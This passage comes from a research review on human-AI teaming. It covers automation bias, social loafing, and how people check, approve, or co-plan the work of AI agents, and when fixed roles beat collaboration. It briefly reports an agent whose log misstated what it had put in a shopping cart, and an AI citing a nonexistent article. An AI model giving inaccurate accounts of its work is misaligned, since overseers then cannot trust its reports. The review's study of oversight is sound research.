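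People who were held accountable may simply have put more effort into whatever they expected to be judged on, rather than regaining a sense of responsibility that the automation had taken away. The result for speed fits this simpler explanation, because people held accountable for speed also had to answer to someone and were no more careful. A fire service that judged rescuers on rooms searched per hour probably shouldn't expect them to make more second checks.

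In the 1999 experiment, Skitka analyzed questionnaire answers from 39 users of the aid. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Over-trust is a poor explanation, because the users on average underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. However, they answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been describing how they had worked rather than a belief that made them careless.

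Pilots responded less to accountability than students did. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but this might be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more, whatever an experimenter tells them. Imposed accountability may also add little for professionals who already expect to answer for mistakes.

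*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) provides the best evidence that people monitor more carefully when their individual performance is visible. In the experiment, people monitored automation alone or with another person. Those who shared the job and expected no individual feedback did fewer cross-checks and detected 25% fewer automation failures than people who worked alone. Two such people together did no better than one person. When people sharing the job expected individual feedback, they checked and detected failures about as well as those working alone, and two together did better than one. The experiment measured both checking and detection, which few studies of human-machine teams do.

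### Redundant work and interdependent work

In redundant work, two team members perform the same function, so the job gets done if either succeeds. A team can combine redundant and interdependent work, as the circuit-board inspectors did when they used the robot's marks and then searched the same boards again. The risk of loafing depends on what happens when the person stops paying attention.

| Arrangement | Example from the building search | If the rescuer stops paying attention | When somebody notices |
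|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant check | The rescuer rechecks rooms the robot reports as empty | Nothing changes unless the robot was wrong | Perhaps never |
| Work in sequence | The robot flags warm shapes and the rescuer judges them | Pictures pile up, or the rescuer approves them without looking | Soon if they pile up, late if the rescuer approves them |
| Joint action | The rescuer steers while the robot keeps its grip | The robot stays stuck in the doorway | At once |

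Advocates of interdependence can point out that the experiments on loafing nearly all belong in the first two rows. The students who double-checked Panda's boards were rarely needed, and nobody on the team could see whether they were paying attention. The co-pilots were in much the same position. But at the doorway, the robot can't move without the rescuer, so any lack of effort by the rescuer would be noticeable.

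Research on human teams supports this reply, since people loaf more when their contributions are redundant or hard to identify. But in the 2018 experiment, making individual contributions visible helped without any new interdependence. Both people still had the same job, and the promise of individual feedback was enough. A designer who allocates functions could do the same by recording who confirmed each empty room and later telling rescuers how many victims they had found or missed.

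Making someone's work indispensable may also fail to keep them careful about the part that matters. In the student crews, only the pilot could press the buttons, so the pilot's part was both necessary and visible, but the crews still missed events. *Lean back or lean in?* even counts close collaboration among the arrangements in which people may loaf, because the person and the robot share a result and depend on each other. This argument rests on theory rather than an experiment, but it implies that teammates can depend on each other without being individually accountable. If a rescuer and a robot together miss somebody, for example, the team's score won't show which of them made the mistake.

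### Has anyone tested the reply?

No one seems to have directly tested whether teaming with a machine makes people less careful. Such a test would vary how much the team needs a person's contribution, keep the machine the same, and count the failures people catch. Verhagen and colleagues' rain experiment varied interdependence, but its participants could not check the forecasts. Recent studies of loafing with AI have mostly varied or observed other things.

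*Idle Minds*, a set of experiments presented in January 2025, found that the effect of AI on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and on people's confidence in their own knowledge. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) suggests that people who dislike teamwork and care little about winning may be more likely to rely blindly on a machine teammate, but leaves the question to future research. An experiment on team structure would need to measure such differences between people or balance them across its groups.

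In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) gave seven groups of four people a chatbot to help them brainstorm. Some participants left the effort to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI doesn't inherently increase loafing. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect with only seven groups, and because the task was brainstorming, participants had no machine failures to catch.

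*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), the study closest to the question, varied how prominent an AI agent was in a group discussion. Participants with strong preferences reported less loafing when the agent was a full participant than when it stayed at the edge or in a separate space. Those with more flexible preferences reported no difference. This is mildly encouraging for people who want machines to be teammates, since neither group reported less effort when the agent was more prominent. But the overall effect was borderline, and the circuit-board experiment showed that people's reports of their own effort may be a poor guide to how attentive they are.

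Research on felt responsibility gives conflicting results. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Human-Robot Teams* (Brauckhoff and Kunold) cites a 2018 study in which people who completed a joint task with a robot reported a weaker sense of having caused the outcome. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in four studies with about 1,800 participants. People imagined or read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without learning which member was at fault. They assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined themselves as the human.

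Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and they think this explains the shift. If people expected to be blamed, they might check an AI teammate more carefully than a human one. But these participants judged a mistake in a scenario after it had happened, and did none of the work that led to it. The students who inspected boards after Panda also reported feeling responsible, but still found fewer of the defects it had missed.

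## How can people share work with AI agents that plan and act on their own?

People can check an AI agent's finished work, approve its actions one at a time, agree on a plan with it before it starts, or work with it throughout on a plan that both can change. No study has shown that any of these arrangements reliably makes people better at catching the agent's mistakes. People catch more mistakes when they can see what led up to an action and can still stop it, but they still miss many.

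### What an agent changes

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, which it uses to carry out tasks over many steps. By late 2026 agents could do a good deal of ordinary computer work. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that operate web, phone and desktop applications through the same screens people use. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that can take a goal, plan the changes, edit files, run tests and keep revising with much less developer involvement than earlier tools needed.

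Organizations that deploy agents still tend to keep people involved in the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. An agent's accuracy when working alone is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. The paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

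The search robot's designer fixed its job in advance. An agent writes its own plan, so it decides much of the division of labor as it works, and the person is left with the remaining work. In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) list two properties that suit agents to teamwork. One is planning and tool use, and the other is conversation, which makes common ground easier to establish.

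Agents also work faster than a person can follow, and their actions are harder to observe than those of a rescue robot driving down a corridor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to track, including the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the data it passes to them and its changes of plan.

### One task, four arrangements

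Suppose a coordinator at the fire station has to move a training exercise from Thursday to Friday, and an agent can change the station's calendar and send email. Six calendar entries mention the exercise. One is a visit by the technician who services the robot's heat sensor. The technician comes to the area only on Thursdays, so that visit can't move, but the coordinator forgets to tell the agent.

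With full delegation, the coordinator types one instruction and turns to other work. The agent moves all six entries, emails everyone listed and reports that it has rescheduled the exercise. The coordinator opens Friday's calendar, sees the exercise there and is satisfied. To find the mistake, the coordinator would have to check the technician's entry, and by then the technician would already have received the email.

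If the coordinator has to approve each action, the agent asks before it moves six entries to Friday and again before it sends nine emails. These requests come in time to prevent the mistake, but they look exactly like what the coordinator asked for.

With joint planning, the agent first writes out its steps: find all entries that mention the exercise, move them to Friday, check that the crews are free and email everyone affected. The coordinator can change any step, for example by adding that the technician's visit stays on Thursday. But the plan doesn't list the six entries, because the agent hasn't looked them up yet. Once the coordinator accepts the plan, the agent carries it out alone, with nobody watching for mistakes such as picking the wrong Friday.

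The coordinator and the agent can also work on one shared record throughout. Yang and colleagues built a prototype, TaskVM, whose record describes the state of the task instead of listing the agent's steps. It shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. Halfway through the exercise, the record might look like this.

| Item | Wanted | Must stay | On screen now |
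|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Friday 9:00 | – | Friday 9:00 |
| Crew briefing | Friday 8:30 | – | Thursday 8:30 |
| Technician's visit | – | Thursday 14:00 | Thursday 14:00 |

Yang and colleagues count a task as validly done if and only if the observed state satisfies both the desired state and the state to be preserved. Here the briefing still fails the first condition. A separate program checks new screenshots, so the agent can't certify its own work. TaskVM also marks which actions the user can reverse, which they can only compensate for, and which are permanent. For example, the coordinator can move a calendar entry back, but can only follow a mistaken email with a correction.

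By the strict definition of interdependence, each member can notice and make up for the other's shortcomings. A final check falls well short of that. It is redundant work, which people tend to put less effort into. Approval resembles a required dependence because the agent can't continue without the coordinator, but the coordinator only answers yes or no and can do so without reading the request. Joint planning creates real interdependence while it lasts, because the coordinator knows about the technician and the agent can search the calendar. Only the shared record lets each correct the other until the work is finished, but the coordinator may never read as far as the technician's row.

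Yurrita and colleagues recommend something close to this last arrangement. Under one of their 24 guidelines, agents and people should coordinate interdependent tasks through shared initiative. The guidelines come from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies, and ten more experts thought the guidelines could help prevent problems. The recommendation is informed opinion, and no results from teams support it yet.

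### Checking finished work

Someone who checks an agent's finished work can usually consult a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants could also edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, so they had most of the arrangements for sharing work available at once.

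Participants still missed many of the agent's mistakes. In one task, they had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Ordering a pizza went better, with one mistake in nine attempts. The log showed that the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

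The second study compared three ways to summarize a trace. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a text that linked each claim to its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still contain an error such as a wrong price.

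For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 seconds with the new display.

The accuracy figures and confidence scores together imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy didn't come from finding more errors. It came entirely from right answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only 12 participants, the size of that difference is uncertain, but a row of green check marks could easily reassure people,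 as a map full of green rooms might.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. People readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread the evidence they had. The coordinator who opens Friday's calendar is making the same kind of generic check.

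The result supports Bainbridge's old demand that automatic systems should fail obviously. It also shows why a user's activity is a poor sign that they are overseeing the AI. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, people described prompting and approving for long stretches without thinking about the content. Some did so on purpose because little was at stake, which Moray and Inagaki would call sensible. Others noticed only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

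### Approving actions and editing plans

How much information an approval request shows strongly affects how often people approve actions they should refuse. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people made 960 approval decisions. Of the requests they should have refused, they approved 55.0% when shown a plain prompt, 32.5% when shown a full log of earlier steps and 24.2% when shown a summary of the consequences, though the difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who face request after request stop paying close attention. The experiment used only a short series of decisions, so it can't show how much of the benefit would last over a month of requests.

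*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the most thorough test of joint planning, also tested step-by-step control. In it, 248 people completed six everyday tasks with an agent, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of that, about half could control the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying the action themselves. This made four groups of about 60. The agent's original plan was flawed in three tasks and correct in the other three.

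After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan or the execution to produce a correct outcome. He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted trust as calibrated when people trusted good work and distrusted bad work. The table gives each group's averages. The figures for trust in the execution exclude tasks where people's edits had made the plan worse.

| What the person could do | Calibrated trust in plan | Calibrated trust in execution | Correct results |
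|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51% | 66% | 54% |
| Control the execution | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 65% | 56% |

Involvement had no measurable effect on trust calibration and no consistent effect on accuracy. People tended to trust every plan, whether good or flawed. Someone who always did this would score exactly 50%, because three of the six plans were good, so the plan figures overstate how well people judged the plans. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of people, depending on the task and group, showed calibrated trust. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

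User involvement helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The currency task needed two exchanges, but the agent's plan put both in one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Of the people who could control the execution, 22% to 23% got a correct result, compared with 3% to 6% of the others. Involvement hurt in the alarm task, where the original plan was correct. The success rate was 89% to 95% in the groups that could not change the plan and 75% to 82% in the groups that could.

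The trip task is some of the best evidence that taking part helps people catch an agent's errors, because they could see the choice and compare it with the instructions. More than three-quarters of them still finished with a wrong result. Taking part also raised their workload and lowered their confidence, though their results were about as good as everyone else's.

The experiment's design may have made joint planning look better than it is in some ways and worse in others. He, Demartini and Gadiraju excluded four participants for producing too many low-quality plans, which could only improve the results of the groups that edited plans. But participants couldn't change the plan once the agent had started, so anyone who noticed a missing step halfway through couldn't add it. More importantly, the task descriptions contained everything the agent needed. Participants could check the agent, but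 unlike the coordinator who knew the technician, they had no knowledge of their own to contribute. A fairer test of interdependence would give the person and the agent each something the other lacked.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which makes many mistakes a current model would avoid. A better agent would probably raise everyone's accuracy, but it might also make calibration harder because people would see fewer errors.

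### Working on a shared plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets the user change the agents' plan throughout. It shows the plan as a chart of linked steps, each assigned to an agent that specializes in search, mathematics, code or common sense. The user can edit the chart, type feedback, run any step and inspect its output. Thirteen people from one research lab used the prototype to correct plans and answer eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average.

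The study claims that trust rose while checking declined, but its two trust scores don't establish a rise because they measure different things. The score before the session, 3.62 on a seven-point scale, was for whether people trusted information from language models to be accurate. The score afterward, 5.54, was for whether they trusted the software to merge and split steps appropriately, which someone can do without trusting its facts.

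The decline in checking is more believable, though the researchers observed it without measuring it. Early on, participants recalculated figures by hand and inspected intermediate results, but in the second half they more often accepted answers that looked plausible. The study took 70 to 171 minutes per person, and He, Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue. People were also hurrying to finish, and some may have learned which steps rarely failed. Everyone worked on a shared plan, so the study can't show whether sharing it slowed the decline. The results do suggest that an editable plan alone won't keep people checking for two hours.

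Better editing tools didn't help people reach correct answers either. Each person used a basic version and one that could also revise a selected part of the plan and merge or split steps automatically. The richer version took less mental effort, but people answered correctly 63.5% of the time with it and 71.2% with the basic one. The difference is four answers out of 52, so it could easily be chance.

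People also told the system what to do far more often than they described a problem, by 169 typed messages to nine. Someone giving only an instruction might order a scan of the storeroom without mentioning that two people may be inside.

TaskVM partly addresses this by recording wanted and protected values, which specify what the result has to satisfy. In an automated benchmark of 36 tasks, TaskVM improved compliance with those requirements but used more computation. Yang and colleagues then had 37 people compare it with a chat interface, replaying the agent's work so that outcomes were the same in both. People reported more trust in TaskVM and felt more able to recover from errors. Since the outcomes were the same, the extra trust came from the interface. That trust may have been justified if people really could undo more, but it doesn't show that they would notice if a protected entry had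 moved.

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose that AI could also maintain shared records of evidence, assumptions and the reasons for decisions. Their paper draws on a workshop with 70 participants and doesn't test the proposal. They also note that a developer may rely on an agent at first, become cautious after a few bad outputs and relax again once it seems reliable. A study that measures trust only once will miss these changes.

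### Does overseeing agents wear away the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can take harmful actions that nobody would detect from the output alone, so people need to supervise them while they work. That requires close attention and a good knowledge of the task. But people used to gain that knowledge by doing the work the agent now does, and approving a stream of mostly acceptable actions encourages quick, habitual judgments. If developers train later agents on those careless approvals, the agents may get worse too.

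This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and it combines two processes that work at different speeds. Attention can fade within an hour and recover after a break, while skill fades much more slowly and returns only with practice. Much of the evidence the paper cites is about people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise an agent. It also cites interviews with developers who felt "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which are more relevant but are still self-reports.

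The nearest measurement comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes what happened after doctors at several centers began using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain some of the drop. The AI was also a detection aid, so its effect may not carry over to agents that plan and act.

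Gan and Gan add a mathematical model of why an organization might let checking skill decline even if it foresees the problem. Their argument requires that the better an automated checker is, the less an extra unit of human skill reduces the chance of missing an error. Practice takes time, so the organization provides less of it as the checker improves.

In one model's worked example, an organization with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organization with a poorer one. When the checker first fails, detection falls to 21.5% in the first organization and 75.0% in the second. These figures depend on the settings chosen for the model, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is. Nobody in the model is complacent, so it usefully supplements psychological explanations by showing that managers could cause the same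 failures through sensible budgeting.

Retraining people after a checker fails doesn't help right away. Suppose training takes four periods to have any effect and people lose 10% of their capability in each period. To keep at least one unit of capability until the training takes effect, the organization has to start with 1.372 units, since 1.372 × 0.9³ is about 1. A cheaper short-term remedy is to let reviewers raise more false alarms. In the illustration, allowing them to reject 20% of good work instead of 5% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

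Other industries already set minimum amounts of practice. US rules require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay on active status, and require an airline pilot to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days. A study of 126 airline pilots supports such minimums, since recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue, maintaining their skill in the underlying work and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. No trial has yet shown that any of these measures preserves people's ability to catch an agent's errors.

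Gan and Gan recommend that organizations measure the ability directly with detection tests. Every few months, the fire station could give its coordinators a rescheduled calendar with known mistakes, once with the agent's help and once without. If they did well alone but missed the same kinds of mistake when the agent reported no problem, the problem would be automation bias, not lost skill. Such tests could also show whether a shared plan preserves skill better than approvals do, since the person still does some of the planning. A shared plan might not, because a coordinator who plans every exercise with an agent may get no practice at finding mistakes such as a technician's visit on the wrong day, despite getting plenty of practice at planning.

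## When does a fixed division of roles work better?

A fixed division tends to work better when one member is clearly better at the whole task, when both would work from the same information, or when decisions come too fast to discuss. Working together is worthwhile when each member can add something the other lacks, but it takes time and lets one member's mistakes spread to the other.

### What working together costs

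Partners who depend on each other have to exchange messages and wait for replies. In Kim's search task, the pairs with divided roles took about 90 seconds longer, apparently because people had to wait for the robot. Such delays therefore arise with divided roles as well as joint action, whenever one member can't go on without the other.

Communication also adds to workload. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2011 study in which one operator directed four simulated vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, particularly when the operator had to communicate.

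A 2011 experiment with unmanned vehicles illustrates the drawbacks of interrupting operators and the need to train them. In Cummings, How and colleagues' *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, operators searched less ground when the software offered a new plan every 30 seconds than when it offered one every two minutes. After about half an hour of training, only nine of the 31 operators worked with the planner as instructed.

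Some of the burden falls on people outside the partnership. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of US desk workers said they had received poor AI-generated work. These workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

A machine's mistakes can spread to the person using it, too. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyzed seven sets of medical diagnoses in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then decided. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the final decision was wrong in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the study. A good machine can also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully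 and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### A break-even calculation

Let *c* be the extra time that joint work takes on each job and *L* the time lost to one mistake. Joint work prevents *p* mistakes per job but introduces *q* new ones. It saves time only if (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the fire station's coordinator spends five minutes longer planning a job with the agent than handing it over. The agent alone makes a mistake in one job in 20, and joint planning prevents 60% of these, so *p* is 0.03. The coordinator also spoils a sound plan in one job in 100, much as people did in the alarm task in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, so *q* is 0.01. Joint planning then saves time overall only if a mistake wastes more than 5 ÷ (0.03 − 0.01) = 250 minutes. A wrong calendar entry seldom wastes that much time, but an unnecessary visit by the technician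 might.

Suppose a better agent makes a mistake in only one job in 200. Joint planning prevents 0.003 mistakes per job but still introduces 0.01, so it makes the results worse even before counting the coordinator's time. The calculation leaves out slower effects, such as any skill the coordinator keeps by planning.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Experiments have found such losses on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

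The human-machine combinations outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The size and direction of this difference depended on the task and on whether the person or the machine was better at it.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party alone (g) |
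|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks of choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating content | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in pictures, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

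These team performance results don't show that divided roles beat joint action. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, which is itself a fixed division of roles. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each party in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, with a confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly evidence against having a person revise the complete decisions of a better machine. The comparison is also strict, because it measures the team against whichever party turned out to be better, and a designer has to guess which one that will be.

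### Have newer models changed the result?

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the figures. By October 2026 the new analysis covered 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

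The second figure comes from just 54 experiments, because few had also tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20, so the problem persists, but there is little reason to think it has grown. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models well behind the best available in late 2026.

In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of dividing the labor. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as exploratory, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided labor may differ in other ways. Still, it is the most direct support for function allocation in either analysis.

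The medical data show how combinations can lose. In the table, the last two columns come from Campagner and colleagues' counts.

| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Right answers changed after wrong advice | Wrong answers kept despite right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 84% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 59% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 63% |
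| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 66% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 19% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 66% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 23% |

In the last three studies, where doctors were slightly better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but in the other four it did worse than the AI. Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that the combination fell short mainly because doctors ignored good advice. In those four studies, doctors kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept two-thirds of their wrong answers when it was right. Having to commit to an answer first may have made them reluctant to change it.

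### Dividing the cases

A designer can also let the machine settle some cases and send the rest to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this arrangement in fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from showing people the prediction. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight and put in less effort when the AI was confident.

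An earlier study of radiologists similarly found that it was best to assign cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and overlooked how much its information overlapped with their own.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the second mistake. When a person and an AI have largely different information, the two together can outperform the AI alone, even if the AI is somewhat better than the person. When their information overlaps heavily, the AI alone is the best choice as soon as it is more capable than the person. In the building search, a rescuer adds little by rereading the robot's heat scan, but can contribute the caretaker's tip, which the robot could not have known.

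*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It sets rules for when to release an agent's answers and when to pass them to experts, to automate as much as possible while controlling the error rate among released answers. Experts still have to evaluate enough answers to set the rules. Dividing cases also fails when the machine is confidently wrong, as the heat sensor would be if thick insulation hid a person.

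### People who feel they should contribute

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found that people don't simply follow a machine that is better than they are. They asked 80 students to pick out faulty products, first alone and then with an aid that recommended an answer each time. Half the students had an aid that was better than they were, and half had one that was worse. Half of each group also learned after every decision whether they had been right.

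The table gives their sensitivity, a measure of how well someone tells good products from faulty ones. In this task, a score of 1.8 corresponds to about 82% correct answers and 2.6 to about 90%.

| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse than the students | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

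The better aid did not significantly improve the performance of students without feedback, and the worse aid lowered students' performance whether or not they had feedback. Students said they trusted the worse aid less than they trusted themselves, but they still followed some of its advice.

Overconfidence can't explain why students used a bad aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students treated the task as teamwork with no clear assignment of responsibility, so they felt they should both listen to the aid and contribute something themselves. That would explain both mistakes, but the experiment didn't vary how the students understood their role. Adding a group whose instructions made one party responsible for each decision would have tested this explanation. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend forming a team only when the person and the aid use different information or methods, and otherwise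 giving the task to whichever is better at it.

### Where human guidance helped

The vehicle experiment met that condition. Each operator supervised four unmanned vehicles on a mission like the one in Hart's study. The planning software assigned tasks and worked out routes, but it could plan only four waypoints ahead. Operators could revise its plans and send vehicles to remote areas it had neglected.

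Cummings and colleagues compared these operators with one who stood in for the software working alone by accepting every plan immediately and never adding a search. Operators who guided the planner found at least 20% more targets at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more. They also searched up to 30% more ground when prompts were frequent, but not when prompts came every two minutes.

Human guidance did not measurably improve tracking or increase the number of hostile targets destroyed. Tracking required rapid calculation, and destroying a target followed clear rules once the operator had identified it.

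The 50% figure comes from the nine participants who had reviewed the plans when prompted. Cummings and colleagues analyzed only this group, partly because it outperformed the other 22 participants. An employer who gave the system to everyone should expect less. Cummings and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the automation made the whole system perform worse.

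They conclude that dividing functions exclusively between people and machines is not effective. Their results support this for searching, but the system also had many fixed roles. Only the software scheduled refueling and assigned tasks to the vehicles, and only the operator could approve a weapon's release.

### Many machines and fast decisions

An operator can't work closely with every machine in a large group. Cummings and colleagues cite research in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If helping each robot through doorways takes 20% of a rescuer's time, the rescuer can manage three robots within that limit. If the rescuer only judges the robots' pictures, and this takes 5% of the time per robot, the number rises to 14. The practical number would be lower, since several robots may need help at once.

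Rebensky and colleagues report that operators in earlier target-tracking studies performed better with two vehicles but found three or more hard to manage. One solution is for operators to set goals for the whole group, as those in the vehicle experiment did, and leave control of the individual machines to the software.

People and machines have even less time to cooperate on fast decisions. The vehicle software could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second, too fast for anyone to discuss each plan. IHMC's robotics team left balance to the walking software for a similar reason. People can still set limits in advance, such as which floors a robot may enter.

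### Who is responsible for a teammate?

Fixed roles can also clarify who is responsible for a decision. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates partly because, as he argues in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book, computers are not responsible participants, legally or morally. He prefers the term "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human control. In SF Magazine, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that people who treat robots as teammates may falsely expect them to take responsibility.

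Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that the word "collaboration" gives machines credit that belongs to the people whose labor produced them, and obscures the often exploitative treatment of those workers. He would call AI a tool or an instrument.

Team researchers reply that the word "teammate" describes how a machine fits into the work. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* argues that people should view AI as a genuine teammate, and stresses that they need to predict what it will do and adjust how much they delegate to it. People can do both without the machine being morally responsible. Choudhuri and colleagues likewise use "co-worker" for a practical role, and say that sharing this role doesn't make people and AI equivalent. An article in Communications of the ACM defends "co-pilot", arguing that the pilot keeps the critical decisions and ultimate responsibility.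 Bruni et al., who build such systems, find the choice between "tool" and "teammate" unproductive and propose "sidekick".

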